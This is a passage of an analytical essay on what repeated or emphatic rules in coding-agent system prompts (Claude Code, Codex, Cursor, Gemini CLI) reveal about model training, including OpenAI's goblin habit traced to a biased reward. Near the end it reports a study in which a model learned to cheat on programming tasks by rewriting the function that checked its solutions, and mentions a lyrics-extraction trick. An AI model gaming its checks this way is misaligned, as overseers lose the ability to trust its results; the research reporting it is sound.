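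An extracted prompt records only one session. Many harnesses assemble the prompt from snippets to suit the task, so Breunig and Sriraman call their copies "not 100% canonical". They consider the copies representative enough because they could extract them consistently and had compared them with public examples. Results also depend on what is counted as part of the prompt. Breunig and Sriraman found Claude Code's prompt to be less than half the length of Codex's or Gemini's, whereas Mason found it to be by far the longest of the three that same month, possibly because only Mason's count includes the descriptions of individual tools, where Claude Code keeps many of its repeated rules.

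The two say the prompts differ because companies correct their own models' quirks and also want their products to behave differently. Only the rules that correct quirks are evidence about training, and the text doesn't mark which rules those are.

In a companion article, nilenso's *How System Prompts Reveal Model Biases*, Sriraman writes that the struggle visible in these prompts "proves that the model is biased in specific ways". He describes his explanations for the bias as conjectures, but the bias itself is also an inference, drawn from the wording of the rules and how often each one appears. His leading example is parallel calls, and he says he hasn't measured how often the agents make them.

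### Parallel tool calls

A coding agent works by making tool calls, which are requests for the harness to read a file, search the code or run a command. A model that needs three files can request all of them in one response, or it can request one, wait for the result and then request the next. The answer is usually the same, but requesting the files one at a time takes three responses instead of one.

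Claude Code's prompt contained the line "You can call multiple tools in a single response" seven times. An instruction to make independent calls together appeared four times. Another instruction, for when users explicitly ask for parallel work, had a capitalized MUST and appeared twice.

The line that appears seven times has no emphasis and isn't a command. One copy was in the general policy on tools and the others were in the instructions for individual tools, which could result from making each tool's instructions complete. Anthropic has since given a different reason for stating tool instructions in both places. It said earlier Claude models sometimes needed the repetition, or followed instructions near the end of the context more closely than those at the start. Anthropic wasn't discussing this line in particular, but its explanation means that some of the repetition addressed a real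 weakness in the models, though one closer to giving earlier instructions less weight than to a trained preference for working serially.

Cursor's prompt was much more forceful, with a whole section named maximize_parallel_tool_calls that included the phrases "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION", "MANDATORY" and "DEFAULT TO PARALLEL". O'Reilly describes the wording in these prompts as escalating, which suggests that the author tried a mild version, saw it fail and wrote a stronger one. But we can't tell that from the order of phrases in a finished prompt, because someone may have written the whole section at once.

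The other prompts were milder. Gemini CLI's prompt had several requests for parallel calls, none in capitals, and Kimi CLI's had one line calling them "HIGHLY RECOMMENDED". Codex CLI's had firm instructions such as "Batch everything", but OpenAI cut these to a single line when it released GPT-5.2. The harness also affects what a prompt mentions. OpenAI's *Commit Graph* (2025), a log of changes to Codex, shows that OpenAI enabled parallel calls on November 18, 2025. An earlier prompt would have had little reason to mention them, whatever the model's habits.

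Sriraman's two main conjectures are that models may never have learned that the harness will run a batch of calls at the same time, or that the simulated environments used in training may run tools one at a time and give no reward for speed. The joint post with Breunig adds that most training examples of agents at work are probably serial, perhaps because those are easier to debug. A missing reward for speed would only fail to teach models to batch their calls, while thousands of serial examples would teach them to make calls one at a time.

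The companies' training records could show whether training rewarded correct answers and ignored time. Without those records, we can still test a prediction. If training did this, a model should make tool calls one at a time only where that takes longer but does no other harm. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes something close to that. The model makes parallel calls when a request names several things to fetch, but in coding work, where the task only implies what to fetch next, it may make one call per turn, without lowering the quality of its answers.

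So the tendency is real in at least one 2026 model, but it is narrower than Sriraman's account suggests. To counter it, Anthropic recommends adding one calm sentence each time the harness returns results. Its software hides the earlier copies, so only the latest reaches the model.

Anthropic's documentation also casts doubt on the idea that Claude Code's prompt was needed to overcome strong contrary training. *Choosing a model*, from the Claude 4 period, describes those models' parallel tool use as "excellent" by default. The company's current prompting guide reports a "high success rate" without any instruction and about 100% with one. The guide doesn't give the exact rate without an instruction, so the failure rate might be one in 20 or one in four, but in either case the model would usually comply without being told to.

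A fault in the harness can produce the same symptom. After a batch of calls, the harness should return all the results in one message. If it sends each result separately, the conversation looks like a series of single calls, and the model continues the pattern. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* lists this as the most common reason Claude stops making parallel calls. A developer who didn't know that might add a seventh copy of the rule instead of fixing the message format.

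The same page suggests dividing the number of tool calls by the number of messages that contain any. Twelve calls in 12 messages give 1.0, and 12 calls in four messages give 3.0. But some calls depend on earlier results. An agent can't open a file before a search has found it, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly could still score 1.0 on a task where every step depends on the last. A fairer test would count only the calls that could have been sent together.

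### Comments in code

Comments are notes that programmers leave in code for other people, and the computer ignores them. Sriraman writes that every system prompt seems to tell the model not to add comments, and he quotes four vendors.

| Agent | Main rule | Further rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | No comments on trivial or obvious code | Explain why, not how; put comments above the code, not beside it; no narration of actions (stated twice) |
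| Gemini CLI | Comment sparingly, on why rather than what | "NEVER talk to the user" or describe changes through comments |
| Codex CLI, older | Remove nearly all the inline comments the model has added | Check for them before finishing, and remove even those that look normal |
| Codex CLI, newer | Add brief comments where code doesn't explain itself | Use them rarely, and don't restate what a line does |
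| Claude Code | No comments unless the user asks or the code is complex | None on code the model didn't change; no messages to the user in comments |

The rules agree less than Sriraman's summary implies. The newer Codex prompt calls for some comments, and Cursor's rule is about where to put them. Google and Anthropic both prohibit using comments to talk to the user, which is a more unusual fault than writing too many. The older Codex rule is the most suggestive. OpenAI told the model to go back and delete its own comments, probably because asking it not to write them hadn't been enough.

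Sriraman conjectures that models learn to comment heavily from tutorials, notebooks and solutions to programming contests, which explain far more than professional code does. Sriraman also conjectures that rewards contribute, because post-training encourages models to reason at length and doesn't penalize comments, so the reasoning may spill into the code.

One observation in the joint post supports the second explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 will reason in code comments if a user turns off thinking, the separate space where it normally works through a problem before answering. That makes sense if training taught the model to reason in writing wherever it can. Such training doesn't explain comments that merely label an obvious line, which look more like tutorial comments.

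A researcher could separate these two causes by having an open model complete the same unfinished programs before and after post-training. If the model already writes too many comments before post-training, the pretraining text is the more likely cause. If the excess appears only afterwards, it probably comes from the examples and rewards used in post-training. Comparing the finished model's code with thinking turned on and off would then show how many of the comments are reasoning that the model would otherwise do in its thinking.

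Claude Code's rules about comments probably don't have a single cause, judging by Anthropic's own explanations. Anthropic says it used to limit comments because earlier models often got them wrong. That is a problem of accuracy rather than quantity, and neither of Sriraman's conjectures addresses it. The rule against commenting on unchanged code also appears, nearly word for word, in Anthropic's prompting guide, as part of a remedy for overengineering in Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The guide lists it with bans on unrequested features and needless error handling, so the problem there is doing more than the user asked, and extra comments are just one form of it.

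### A misspelled tool

Some rules are so specific that someone probably wrote them after seeing the mistake. Codex CLI edits files with a tool named apply_patch, and its prompt includes the instruction "NEVER try applypatch or apply-patch, only apply_patch". Cursor's prompt has a similar rule against using a nonexistent command called ApplyPatch.

In nilenso's catalog of odd rules, Sriraman suspects that the model learned older names for this tool from the harness used in training, and that engineers later had to override the habit. He argues that the naming error isn't an ordinary slip, since models rarely get tool names wrong and no other tool needs such a correction.

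There is good evidence that the mistake happened. In their notes on an August 2025 change to Codex, OpenAI engineers described "applypatch" as an occasional misspelling that the software already handled like the correct name. The change made both spellings working commands. OpenAI had also found that GPT-4.1 sometimes called the tool in an invalid but predictable way, which looks more like a learned habit than random noise. Vaughan (2026) writes in *The V4A Diff Format* that OpenAI put significant training effort into the patch format, so the model had many chances to pick up related habits.

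None of this shows that an old tool name was the source. Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, has long included a sample file called applypatch-msg in new projects, so models could have seen that spelling in ordinary training text. The hyphenated version may come from an error message, also added in the August 2025 change, that refers to the tool as "apply-patch". A model that triggered the message would read the wrong name in its own conversation. To support Sriraman's conjecture, OpenAI would have to show that the training harness once used the misspelled names, or that models trained without that harness don't make the mistake.

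The developer brandonwie found the capitalized rule in the text of the installed Codex program. If that version also accepted "applypatch", as earlier versions had, the rule prohibited a mistake that did little harm.

In September 2025 an OpenAI engineer measured the effect of a related prompt change. The engineer estimated that Codex made 22% of its file edits without the apply_patch tool, for example by writing a Python script, then changed the prompt and ran three test tasks. Those tests showed no such edits, apart from a few irregular calls when less than 10% of the model's context remained. The engineer's note doesn't give the number of edits in the tests. Still, before-and-after measurements like this are rare, and here written instructions seem to have been enough to suppress a common fault.

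### Composer's denials

Cursor's prompt for its own model, Composer, has two rules about identity, both beginning with "IMPORTANT". One gives the model's name and maker, and the other says the model is not a GPT, Grok, Gemini or Claude model, "nor any publicly known language model".

Sriraman attributes the denials to famous names in the training data, by analogy with open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which sometimes identify themselves as ChatGPT. One could test this by asking Composer who it is a few hundred times with no system prompt and counting the names it gives. If it often answers "ChatGPT", the second rule is a prompt patch for that error, but if it answers that it doesn't know, the rule supplies missing information.

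Prompts routinely tell a model its name. Anthropic gives developers a sentence to add if they want Claude to identify itself correctly, which is not evidence that Claude usually claims to be something else. This practice explains Composer's first rule but not the list of denials, which plausibly has a commercial purpose. Cursor also offers other companies' models, so its customers have reason to ask which one is answering, and some may suspect that Composer is a rival's model under a new label. The last clause of the denial reads like a statement about the product's origin, which goes well beyond correcting a few wrong names.

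### The shared computer

Codex CLI tells the model that the user "is working on the same computer" and can see its work. The model therefore doesn't need to print large files it has already written, or tell the user to save a file or copy code into one.

Sriraman thinks the model behaves as if it were still in ChatGPT, where users have to copy code out of the chat. He found the rule only in Codex's prompt, and he takes this as a sign that the chat habit is especially strong in OpenAI's models. But the Cursor prompt in the study was for GPT-5, also an OpenAI model, so if the habit were that strong, Cursor should have needed a similar rule. This weakens his inference but doesn't refute it, since Cursor might use a different version of the model or control the habit with other instructions.

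Alternatively, the model may lack a fact. It can't tell from a request to fix a bug what appears on the user's screen, and a human contractor working remotely might also paste in the finished file to be safe. Anthropic's advice for Claude Fable 5.1 covers the reverse situation, in which a product hides the output of commands. Developers should tell the model this, because it might otherwise run commands to "show" the user something that never appears.

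One could test the two explanations by cutting the Codex rule down to its opening statement, that the user shares the model's computer. If the model then stops telling users to "save the file", it was only missing information. If it continues until the prompt also includes the explicit instructions, the chat habit is the better explanation.

### The argument from convergence

Several companies' prompts correct the same behavior. Breunig and Sriraman's broadest claim is that this suggests the companies have "common patterns in their training datasets".

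The argument has some force. If, for illustration, each model independently had a 20% chance of developing a habit of making calls one at a time, the chance that all four would do so is 0.16%, so a shared cause would be far more credible than coincidence. Sriraman quotes five agents on parallel calls, but the calculation uses four models because Codex and the Cursor prompt in the study both use OpenAI models. For comments, the four agents use three families of models.

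Sriraman also chose these two topics because they recur across prompts. If he had 50 possible faults to choose from, each with the same odds, the chance that at least one would turn up in all four models by accident would be about 8%. That is still low, but about 50 times higher than the chance for a single fault picked in advance.

Even if coincidence is unlikely, the shared cause could be something other than similar training data. Developers may have used similar rewards, or tuned their models on benchmarks that ignore speed, as Sriraman notes SWE-Bench Pro does. Or the companies may just have the same goal. Everyone who sells a coding agent wants it to be fast, and would have reason to ask for parallel calls even from a model with no tendency toward parallel or sequential calls.

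The companies disagree on some rules. Codex's prompt tells the model not to add tests to a project that has none, while Gemini CLI's tells it to include tests with new features and bug fixes. One model might tend to write too many tests and the other too few, but it's at least as likely that OpenAI and Google have different ideas of good practice. Shared preferences could likewise explain some of the rules that the prompts have in common.

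The best evidence for a shared tendency would come from running all the models in one harness with the rule deleted. Breunig and Sriraman swapped prompts between agents to compare styles of work, but they didn't report counts of parallel calls or comments.

Prompt writers may also borrow from one another, so the five prompts may not be independent observations. OpenAI advises companies that build their own coding agents to start from its Codex prompt. Cursor's "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION" on parallel calls is almost identical to a sentence that Anthropic recommends for Claude. Both begin "For maximum efficiency, whenever you perform multiple" and end "rather than sequentially". It is unclear which came first, but Cursor's version was in a prompt for GPT-5. It may have been written with Claude in mind, before anyone at Cursor had seen GPT-5 fail to make calls in parallel.

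## Have any of these readings been confirmed?

OpenAI has traced one repeated rule to its cause in training. In April 2026 the company published the instructions that Codex gives GPT-5.5. Readers noticed a ban on talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes two identical copies of the ban, one after a rule about tone and the other after a rule against platitudes. Neither has a word in capitals. The instructions are more than 3,500 words long, according to an Ars Technica report quoted on Slashdot, and those for earlier models in the same file don't include the ban.

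OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) appeared on April 29, a day after Gizmodo asked the company for comment. It describes an investigation that had begun months earlier.

### How OpenAI found the cause

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, which were presumably low, and the increase didn't alarm the company.

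A bigger increase with GPT-5.4 prompted another analysis, which found that the words were especially common among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". By these figures, Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

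If goblins had simply become popular on the internet, they would have appeared more evenly across ChatGPT's answers. But their concentration in certain answers wasn't yet evidence that training was the cause, because an instruction to be playful in the prompt could have produced them by itself.

OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model produces many answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. It used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher. If the words had made no difference to the reward, the figure should have been near 50%.

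OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how much the scores differed. The comparison also can't show that the words themselves raised the scores, since answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too. But training makes everything in a rewarded answer more likely, so goblins would have become more common either way.

The company had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet it found that mentions of the two words rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, the rate might have gone from 2% to 6% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. Tripling a rare event's probability adds about 1.1 to its log odds from either starting point. In the log-odds sketch, then, the reward seems to have strengthened the model's tendency to mention goblins by about the same amount in both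 settings.

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the habit spread. Developers also train models on example answers, some of which earlier models wrote. If playful answers earn rewards and some of them mention goblins, the model mentions goblins more often. Some of those answers then become training examples, which make the word even more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's example answers found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. The Codex rule lists all six creatures by name. Most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

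The evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence for the biased reward. OpenAI found the words in the examples, but it doesn't report training a model without those examples to see how much of the habit remained.

### When a habit spreads beyond its prompt

The goblins inspired an experiment that gives some support to the idea of a loop. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin. Some runs used a particular system prompt throughout, some used none, and some started without one and added it later. The researchers then counted mentions of goblins under that prompt and various others.

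| Training | Goblins under the particular prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the particular prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without one, then with the particular prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When Zhao and colleagues trained a model only with a particular system prompt, its behavior without that prompt hardly changed. With the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, for example, the goblin rate was 61.9 points higher than the average under other prompts. But after the model had learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, further training with a particular one also raised the rate when that prompt was absent, from 46.4% to 68.0%. Reusing Nerdy answers as general examples could have had a similar effect at OpenAI.

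The small models' 0.4% doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that mentions of goblins rose everywhere, because OpenAI measured relative increases. A model that almost never mentions goblins could reach 0.4% only through a large relative increase. The training also differed, since Zhao and colleagues gave the models finished answers to learn from instead of rewarding the models' own answers.

How far a habit spread beyond its training prompt depended heavily on what that prompt was. When Llama-3.1-8B learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. Across four habits and 15 prompts, habits tended to stay more confined to the training prompt when that prompt caused a larger change in the model's internal activity, relative to no system prompt (correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama). A developer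 who trains a habit under a bland prompt can therefore expect it to appear under almost any prompt.

### Why GPT-5.5 needed a written rule

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored mentions of creatures and filtered out examples that contained the words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy option. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed at once, and OpenAI added the ban. The company describes Codex as "quite nerdy" itself, so using the model there may have brought out the habit.

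This confirms the most important step in the argument from a repeated rule to training, which is that the model had a tendency to break the rule and that training had put it there. It doesn't confirm that a single plain statement had failed, because OpenAI doesn't explain why the ban appears twice or report how often GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures with one copy of the ban, two copies or none. OpenAI had rewarded playfulness in one personality, and the goblins were an unintended side effect, much like Claude's "Certainly".

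Zhao and colleagues measured how well a written rule works against a habit known to come from training, with widely varying results. They trained Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request when it had no system prompt. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests cut acceptance from 100% to 26.2%, though the model had accepted none before this training. In another test, the model learned through rewards to cheat on programming problems by rewriting the function that checked its solutions. It cheated in 49.8% of answers under its training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that prohibited cheating, a difference well within the variation between runs.

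Changing the training worked far better. The researchers penalized the model when its answers without a system prompt drifted from those it had originally given. Cheating then fell to 0.2% or less under all four prompts they tested, and the model kept most of the accuracy it had gained from training.

### What outsiders could work out

Before OpenAI published its account, outsiders had many theories. Gizmodo considered whether the creatures were markers planted to detect attacks on the prompt, but thought random words would work better for that. Others suspected a publicity stunt. A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested that a tester had seen the model call software bugs "gremlins", an old engineering term, and mistaken the habit for an obsession.

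Some people had better evidence than the prompt. A Google employee posted a search of his chat logs showing that a GPT-5.5 agent had used "goblin" several times in one day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons". LM Arena, a site where people compare models, also found signs of the habit in its traffic. Outsiders could establish that the fault was real, but not where it came from.

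One attempt to find the cause by experiment went wrong. The LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later* reports several short tests of the GPT-5 models, each with ten answers. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. Asked what it would like to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The post treats these results as evidence against a training artifact and leans toward a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

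But the habit appeared in metaphors, and most of the tests asked for a single word. The samples were also too small. A tic that appears in 5% of answers will be missing from a set of ten about 60% of the time. The guess about personas was partly right, since the setting did affect how often goblins appeared, but it was a mistake to treat personas as an alternative explanation to training.

The prompt's history was also misleading. The goblins had been increasing since at least GPT-5.1, but the report quoted on Slashdot suggested that OpenAI was facing a new problem, since the instructions for earlier models had no such ban. The new rule shows only when OpenAI decided to write one. Readers of the prompt could not see the internal records of the biased reward, the goblins in the example answers and the date when GPT-5.5 began training.

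### Rules that vanish when a new model arrives

If companies often fix faults through training, some rules should disappear from prompts when a new model arrives, as Anthropic's rule against "Certainly" did. Outsiders can see that a rule is gone, but they usually have to guess why.

*Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities* (Breunig, 2025) compares the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. Breunig reported that all the "hot-fixes" he had identified in the older prompt were gone, and concluded that Anthropic was "almost certainly" addressing those behaviors through reinforcement learning. The missing rules included a ban on hackneyed imagery in poems and the letter-counting and puzzle instructions, whose removal Willison had also noticed. As evidence, Breunig cited Claude 4's ability to count letters without help. Willison's tests agreed on counting but not on puzzles,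 and Breunig doesn't report testing the model's poems.

One hotfix on Breunig's list stated that Donald Trump was president. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that the Opus 4.6 prompt still included this sentence in February 2026, so it had either survived the supposed clear-out or returned later. He explains that without it the model would deny that Trump was president, because of its knowledge cutoff and because it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the sentence from the prompt for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026. New training probably did make this rule unnecessary, but by adding more recent text rather than by rewarding better behavior.

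OpenAI cut Codex's instructions on parallel calls to one line with GPT-5.2, but the reason is less clear. Sriraman inferred that the company was probably rewarding newer models for making parallel calls. The new model might instead have become better at following instructions. In the log-odds sketch, a model with a contrary tendency of −3 follows a rule worth 2.5 in 38% of cases. If training raises the rule's effect to 5.5, compliance rises to 92% even though the tendency hasn't changed. OpenAI could then drop the repeated commands, but if it also removed the one remaining line, compliance would fall to 5%.

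OpenAI may also have removed the longer instructions simply to tidy up the prompt. Codex had supported parallel calls only since November 2025, so those instructions were less than three months old when Sriraman wrote about their removal.

Claude Code once had a rule against excessive praise, with "You're absolutely right" as an example of what to avoid. Anthropic removed the rule with Opus 4.6, and nilenso credits reinforcement learning. But Anthropic removed the entire section on tone and style at the same time, so the removal is weak evidence about any single rule. nilenso also reports that the rule had never worked well enough, so Anthropic may have deleted it for that reason, even if the model still praised users too much.

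### Rules that moved or came back

Some instructions that appear to have been removed from a prompt have only been moved. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the prompts before and after Anthropic introduced Sonnet 4.5 that September. Anthropic deleted a rule never to commit changes (save them to the project's history) unless the user asked, but added the same rule, in slightly different words, to a new section on using Git safely. Someone searching for deleted lines could easily miss that the rule had been added back.

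The comparison also shows that Anthropic softened several emphatic rules. It replaced "You MUST answer concisely with fewer than 4 lines" with a statement that concise answers are generally shorter than four lines. Anthropic also deleted "DO NOT ADD ***ANY*** COMMENTS unless asked". The developer who made the comparison thought the deleted rules were workarounds that training had made unnecessary. But the copy of Claude Code's prompt that Breunig and Sriraman studied five months later again included a rule against adding comments, without capitals and with an exception for complex code. Training may have weakened the habit enough for milder wording to work, but Anthropic evidently still thought a rule was necessary.

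Instructions about parallel work changed in the opposite direction. The developer found that Sonnet 4.5 ran several operations at once much more readily, yet Anthropic added explicit advice to send independent commands together. Instructions about a behavior can therefore increase even when the model already does it more readily.

A dropped rule can also return in a later model's prompt. The prompt for Opus 4.6 banned the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic removed the ban for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, then found the same ban among the additions to the prompt for Fable 5.1, with the explanation that the words sound disingenuous. Fable is a different line of models from Opus, so it may have picked up the habit separately.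 Or Opus 4.7 may have kept the habit without a rule against it. The prompts can't settle the matter, but counting how often both models use the words without the ban would.

O'Reilly reports that Breunig noticed Claude Code's prompt getting shorter after each model release and then growing again. Breunig suggests that Anthropic corrects unreliable behavior with prompt patches, then trains those corrections into the next model. His article with Sriraman describes a less regular pattern, in which the prompt's length "bounces around a bit" but trends upward overall. Both descriptions can be right if Anthropic cuts less from the prompt after each release than it adds before the next one.

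Length is a crude measure, though, because a prompt can also grow when the product gains features, and a release is a convenient time to reorganize it. Anthropic gave several such reasons for its 80% cut in 2026. It moved the instructions for code review and verification into separate files that the model opens when needed, and it moved advice on using tools into the tools' own descriptions. It also dropped examples that limited what newer models would try and rules that clashed with users' requests. Anthropic does credit the new models with better judgment, but a general improvement doesn't show that it trained each deleted rule into them.

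Better evidence that models learn parts of Claude Code in training comes from Pi, a competing open-source harness. Models kept behaving as though they were inside Claude Code and calling its tools, and Pi's developer had to keep correcting them in the prompt. This suggests that the models had learned Claude Code's environment during training, but it doesn't show that they had also learned its rules about comments or praise.

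### Other faults that makers have explained

xAI, the maker of Grok, publicly linked new prompt lines to specific faults in July 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about something, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for the views of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. xAI told the model to distrust outside sources about its own identity and to base its answers on independent analysis. It later added the words "even when asked" to one of the instructions, perhaps because the earlier version hadn't been enough.

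These rules corrected real faults, but xAI gave no failure rates and didn't identify a cause in training. The surname problem could arise in any model that lacks an answer and has a search tool.

A prompt can cause the fault that a later rule corrects. Earlier that month, xAI had blamed a series of antisemitic replies partly on an instruction telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small change to a prompt wouldn't make other companies' models produce such replies. If he is right, the instruction triggered them only because Grok's safety training was weak.

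Anthropic included a training-related explanation in the prompt for Claude Opus 5. In a notice there, the company says it suspended access to two other models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on July 1. It explains that these events came after Claude's training data ended, and tells the model to confirm them instead of denying them. The stated cause is missing information rather than a habit that training rewarded.

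For the Codex rule about editing files, an OpenAI engineer estimated in a note that 22% of edits bypassed the intended tool, a kind of measurement that xAI and Anthropic didn't give. But the engineer didn't trace those edits to anything in the model's training.

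## Why might authors repeat a rule the model already follows?

OpenAI's goblin ban addressed a habit the model really had, but an author may also repeat or capitalize a rule that the model already follows nearly every time. The author may fear a rare failure, hesitate to delete old text, imitate someone else's prompt or want a certain style. Sometimes the software that assembles the prompt repeats the rule without anyone intending it.

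### When one breach is too many

How often a model can acceptably break a rule depends on how much harm each breach does. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million questions a day using web search, and copies too much from a source in one answer out of 10,000. It follows the rule 99.99% of the time but still breaks it 1,000 times a day. In the log-odds sketch, a second copy of the rule that adds 0.4, about what Lavrenko measured, multiplies rare failures by e^−0.4, or 0.67. Compliance would rise only to 99.993%, too small a change for any ordinary test to detect. But the chatbot would break the rule about 330 fewer times a day, which is worth adding a sentence to the prompt.

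Anthropic has said that it gave particularly strong guidance when it first released Claude Code because it wanted to be sure of avoiding worst cases such as deleted files. The strength of such a rule reflects the worst thing the model might do, which may be very rare.

Any company would word child-safety rules strongly, whatever its model tended to do, because a single failure would be grave. *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, a user's comparison of two extracted prompts, shows nearly the same child-safety rules for both models, with NEVER, MUST NOT and REFUSE in capitals. Since the emphasis is the same for both, it probably reflects the stakes. However, only the Opus 4.8 prompt has a section telling the model to search before "EVERY factual question about the present-day world". A difference like this is better evidence of a fault in one of the models.

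The model may still need a rule that covers a high-stakes situation, though. Anthropic reports that when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its chat website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so at least some of those instructions were necessary.

### The quotation limit in Claude's prompt

The best-known repeated rule in this debate is Fable 5's limit of fewer than 15 quoted words from a source, which appears six or seven times, depending on who counts. Breunig lists six sections that contain it. *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* (2026), an unverified and partly condensed copy that a user posted, roughly shows what each section adds.

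| Section | What it adds |
|---|---|
| search_instructions | The limits in capitals, at the top |
| search_usage_guidelines | A reference back to them, among tips on searching |
| mandatory_copyright_requirements | The full rule, with advice on paraphrasing |
| hard_limits | The numbers again |
| self_check_before_responding | The limits as questions to answer before replying |
| critical_reminders | The limits once more, near the end |

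Breunig describes the statements as increasingly severe and takes them as proof that authors have to fight the weights of even the most advanced models. O'Reilly agrees, and hints that the repetition reveals something about Fable's ability to quote from texts it was trained on. Their reading is plausible, since learning to predict text also helps a model copy it. But these copies of the rule are in the instructions for web search, where the model already has the source in its context and could quote 50 words from it without having memorized anything.

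Anthropic may instead repeat the limit because it fears lawsuits. Willison found the limit already repeated several times in the Claude 4 prompt of May 2025, where its stated purpose was "to ensure legal compliance and avoid harming copyright holders". That prompt also contained three statements that Claude is not a lawyer. Training is unlikely to have given Claude a stubborn belief that it was one, so at least one repeated line in the same block probably came from legal caution.

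Anthropic has reason to be cautious. *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026) describes a suit in which music publishers want up to $150,000 for each pirated song. They allege the theft of tens of thousands of songs, and damages for 20,000 of them could reach $3 billion. Those damages are for alleged piracy, which a rule in a prompt can't undo, but a chatbot that recites lyrics wouldn't help the company's defense.

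An earlier case bears more directly on what Claude writes. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools* reports that Anthropic agreed with a group of publishers to keep its existing filters on Claude's responses, and to change them only if they remain about as effective. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails* adds that the publishers can report individual failures, which Anthropic must investigate and answer in writing. It is unclear whether the agreement covers the wording of the prompt. But an employee who wanted to delete four of the six copies would have to consider whether it does, so leaving them in is easier.

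Guardrails can also be used in court against the company that builds them. Anthropic argued that the publishers hadn't alleged it knew of specific infringements by users. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), reports that the court found the publishers' allegations about guardrails sufficient for the claim to proceed. Presumably a company that guards against copying has some idea that copying happens. This resembles Willison's warning-sign argument, but at that stage the publishers only had to allege knowledge plausibly, not prove it.

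The timing of a later addition supports the legal explanation. Within days of the news about Sony and Warner, Willison noticed a long new ban on reproducing lyrics in Fable 5.1's prompt, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. The search instructions had banned lyrics since at least Claude 4, so Anthropic was repeating an old rule in the part of the prompt that applies even without a search. A lawsuit explains the date better than a sudden change in the model. Still, the new ban covers users who paste in a song one line at a time and claim they wrote it, a trick so specific that someone had probably seen it work.

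The quotation limit predates Fable by a year, so Anthropic didn't first write it in response to Fable. Still, every Claude model could share the same tendency to copy. Anthropic also changed the limit, from one short quotation per response for Claude 4 to one per source for Fable 5.

Counting Fable's long quotations with and without the rule would help decide between the two readings. If Fable rarely quotes 15 words even without the rule, it has no strong tendency to quote at length that the rule must overcome. If it often does, and one plain copy of the rule barely helps, Breunig and O'Reilly are right. It is also quite possible that Fable copies freely without the rule and obeys a single statement in all but one of several thousand replies, and that Anthropic added the other copies to prevent those rare failures. Both readings would then be partly true. An outsider would need a lot of replies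 to find out, since even 30,000 without a breach would show only that the rate is probably below one in 10,000. Anthropic's edit history might give a quicker answer. If one person wrote all six statements on the same afternoon, the later ones were not a response to the earlier ones failing.

### Copies that come from assembly

A prompt that looks like a single document is often assembled by software from separate pieces. After Anthropic accidentally leaked Claude Code's source code, *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) mapped the pieces the program combines. The program always includes some of them and adds others only under certain conditions. For example, the section on using tools covers only the tools available in that session. About 50 tools have separate descriptions, many with their own conditions, and the program can attach further reminders to the user's messages.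 Piebald, a company that tracks these prompts, also says that Claude Code has no single system prompt.

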